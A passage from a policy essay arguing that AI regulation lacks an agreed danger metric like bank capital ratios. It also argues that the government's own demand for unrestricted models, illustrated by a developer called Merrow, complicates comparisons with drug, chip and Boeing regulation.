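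Bank regulators could use capital ratios as a trigger for intervention, but even those ratios did not reveal the trouble at Silicon Valley Bank. AI has no comparable agreed measure of danger. A biology test covers only one risk, and a model might fail it one month and pass the next because somebody changed a filter. Laboratories can still publish and repeat such a test, which makes a narrow biology rule more practical than a single scale running from disclosure to conservatorship. A law that put Merrow under a conservator when its "danger score" passed some level would give enormous power to whoever wrote the score.

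The hardest difference to deal with may be that the government wants AI models for itself. The FDA has no use for a blocked cancer drug, but the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies want the most capable models, with as few restrictions as possible. Steel and advanced chips are also strategic goods, and the government used its powers over both to get things that had little to do with the original risk. Boeing is a partial exception to this difference, since it builds military aircraft and The Spokesman-Review notes that its sales feature prominently in Trump's trade agreements. But the government wanted more planes from Boeing, so it had a reason to relax the limit. It might want a model from Merrow that the public can't have, and a regulator that blocked the model's release would leave the government free to ask for it.
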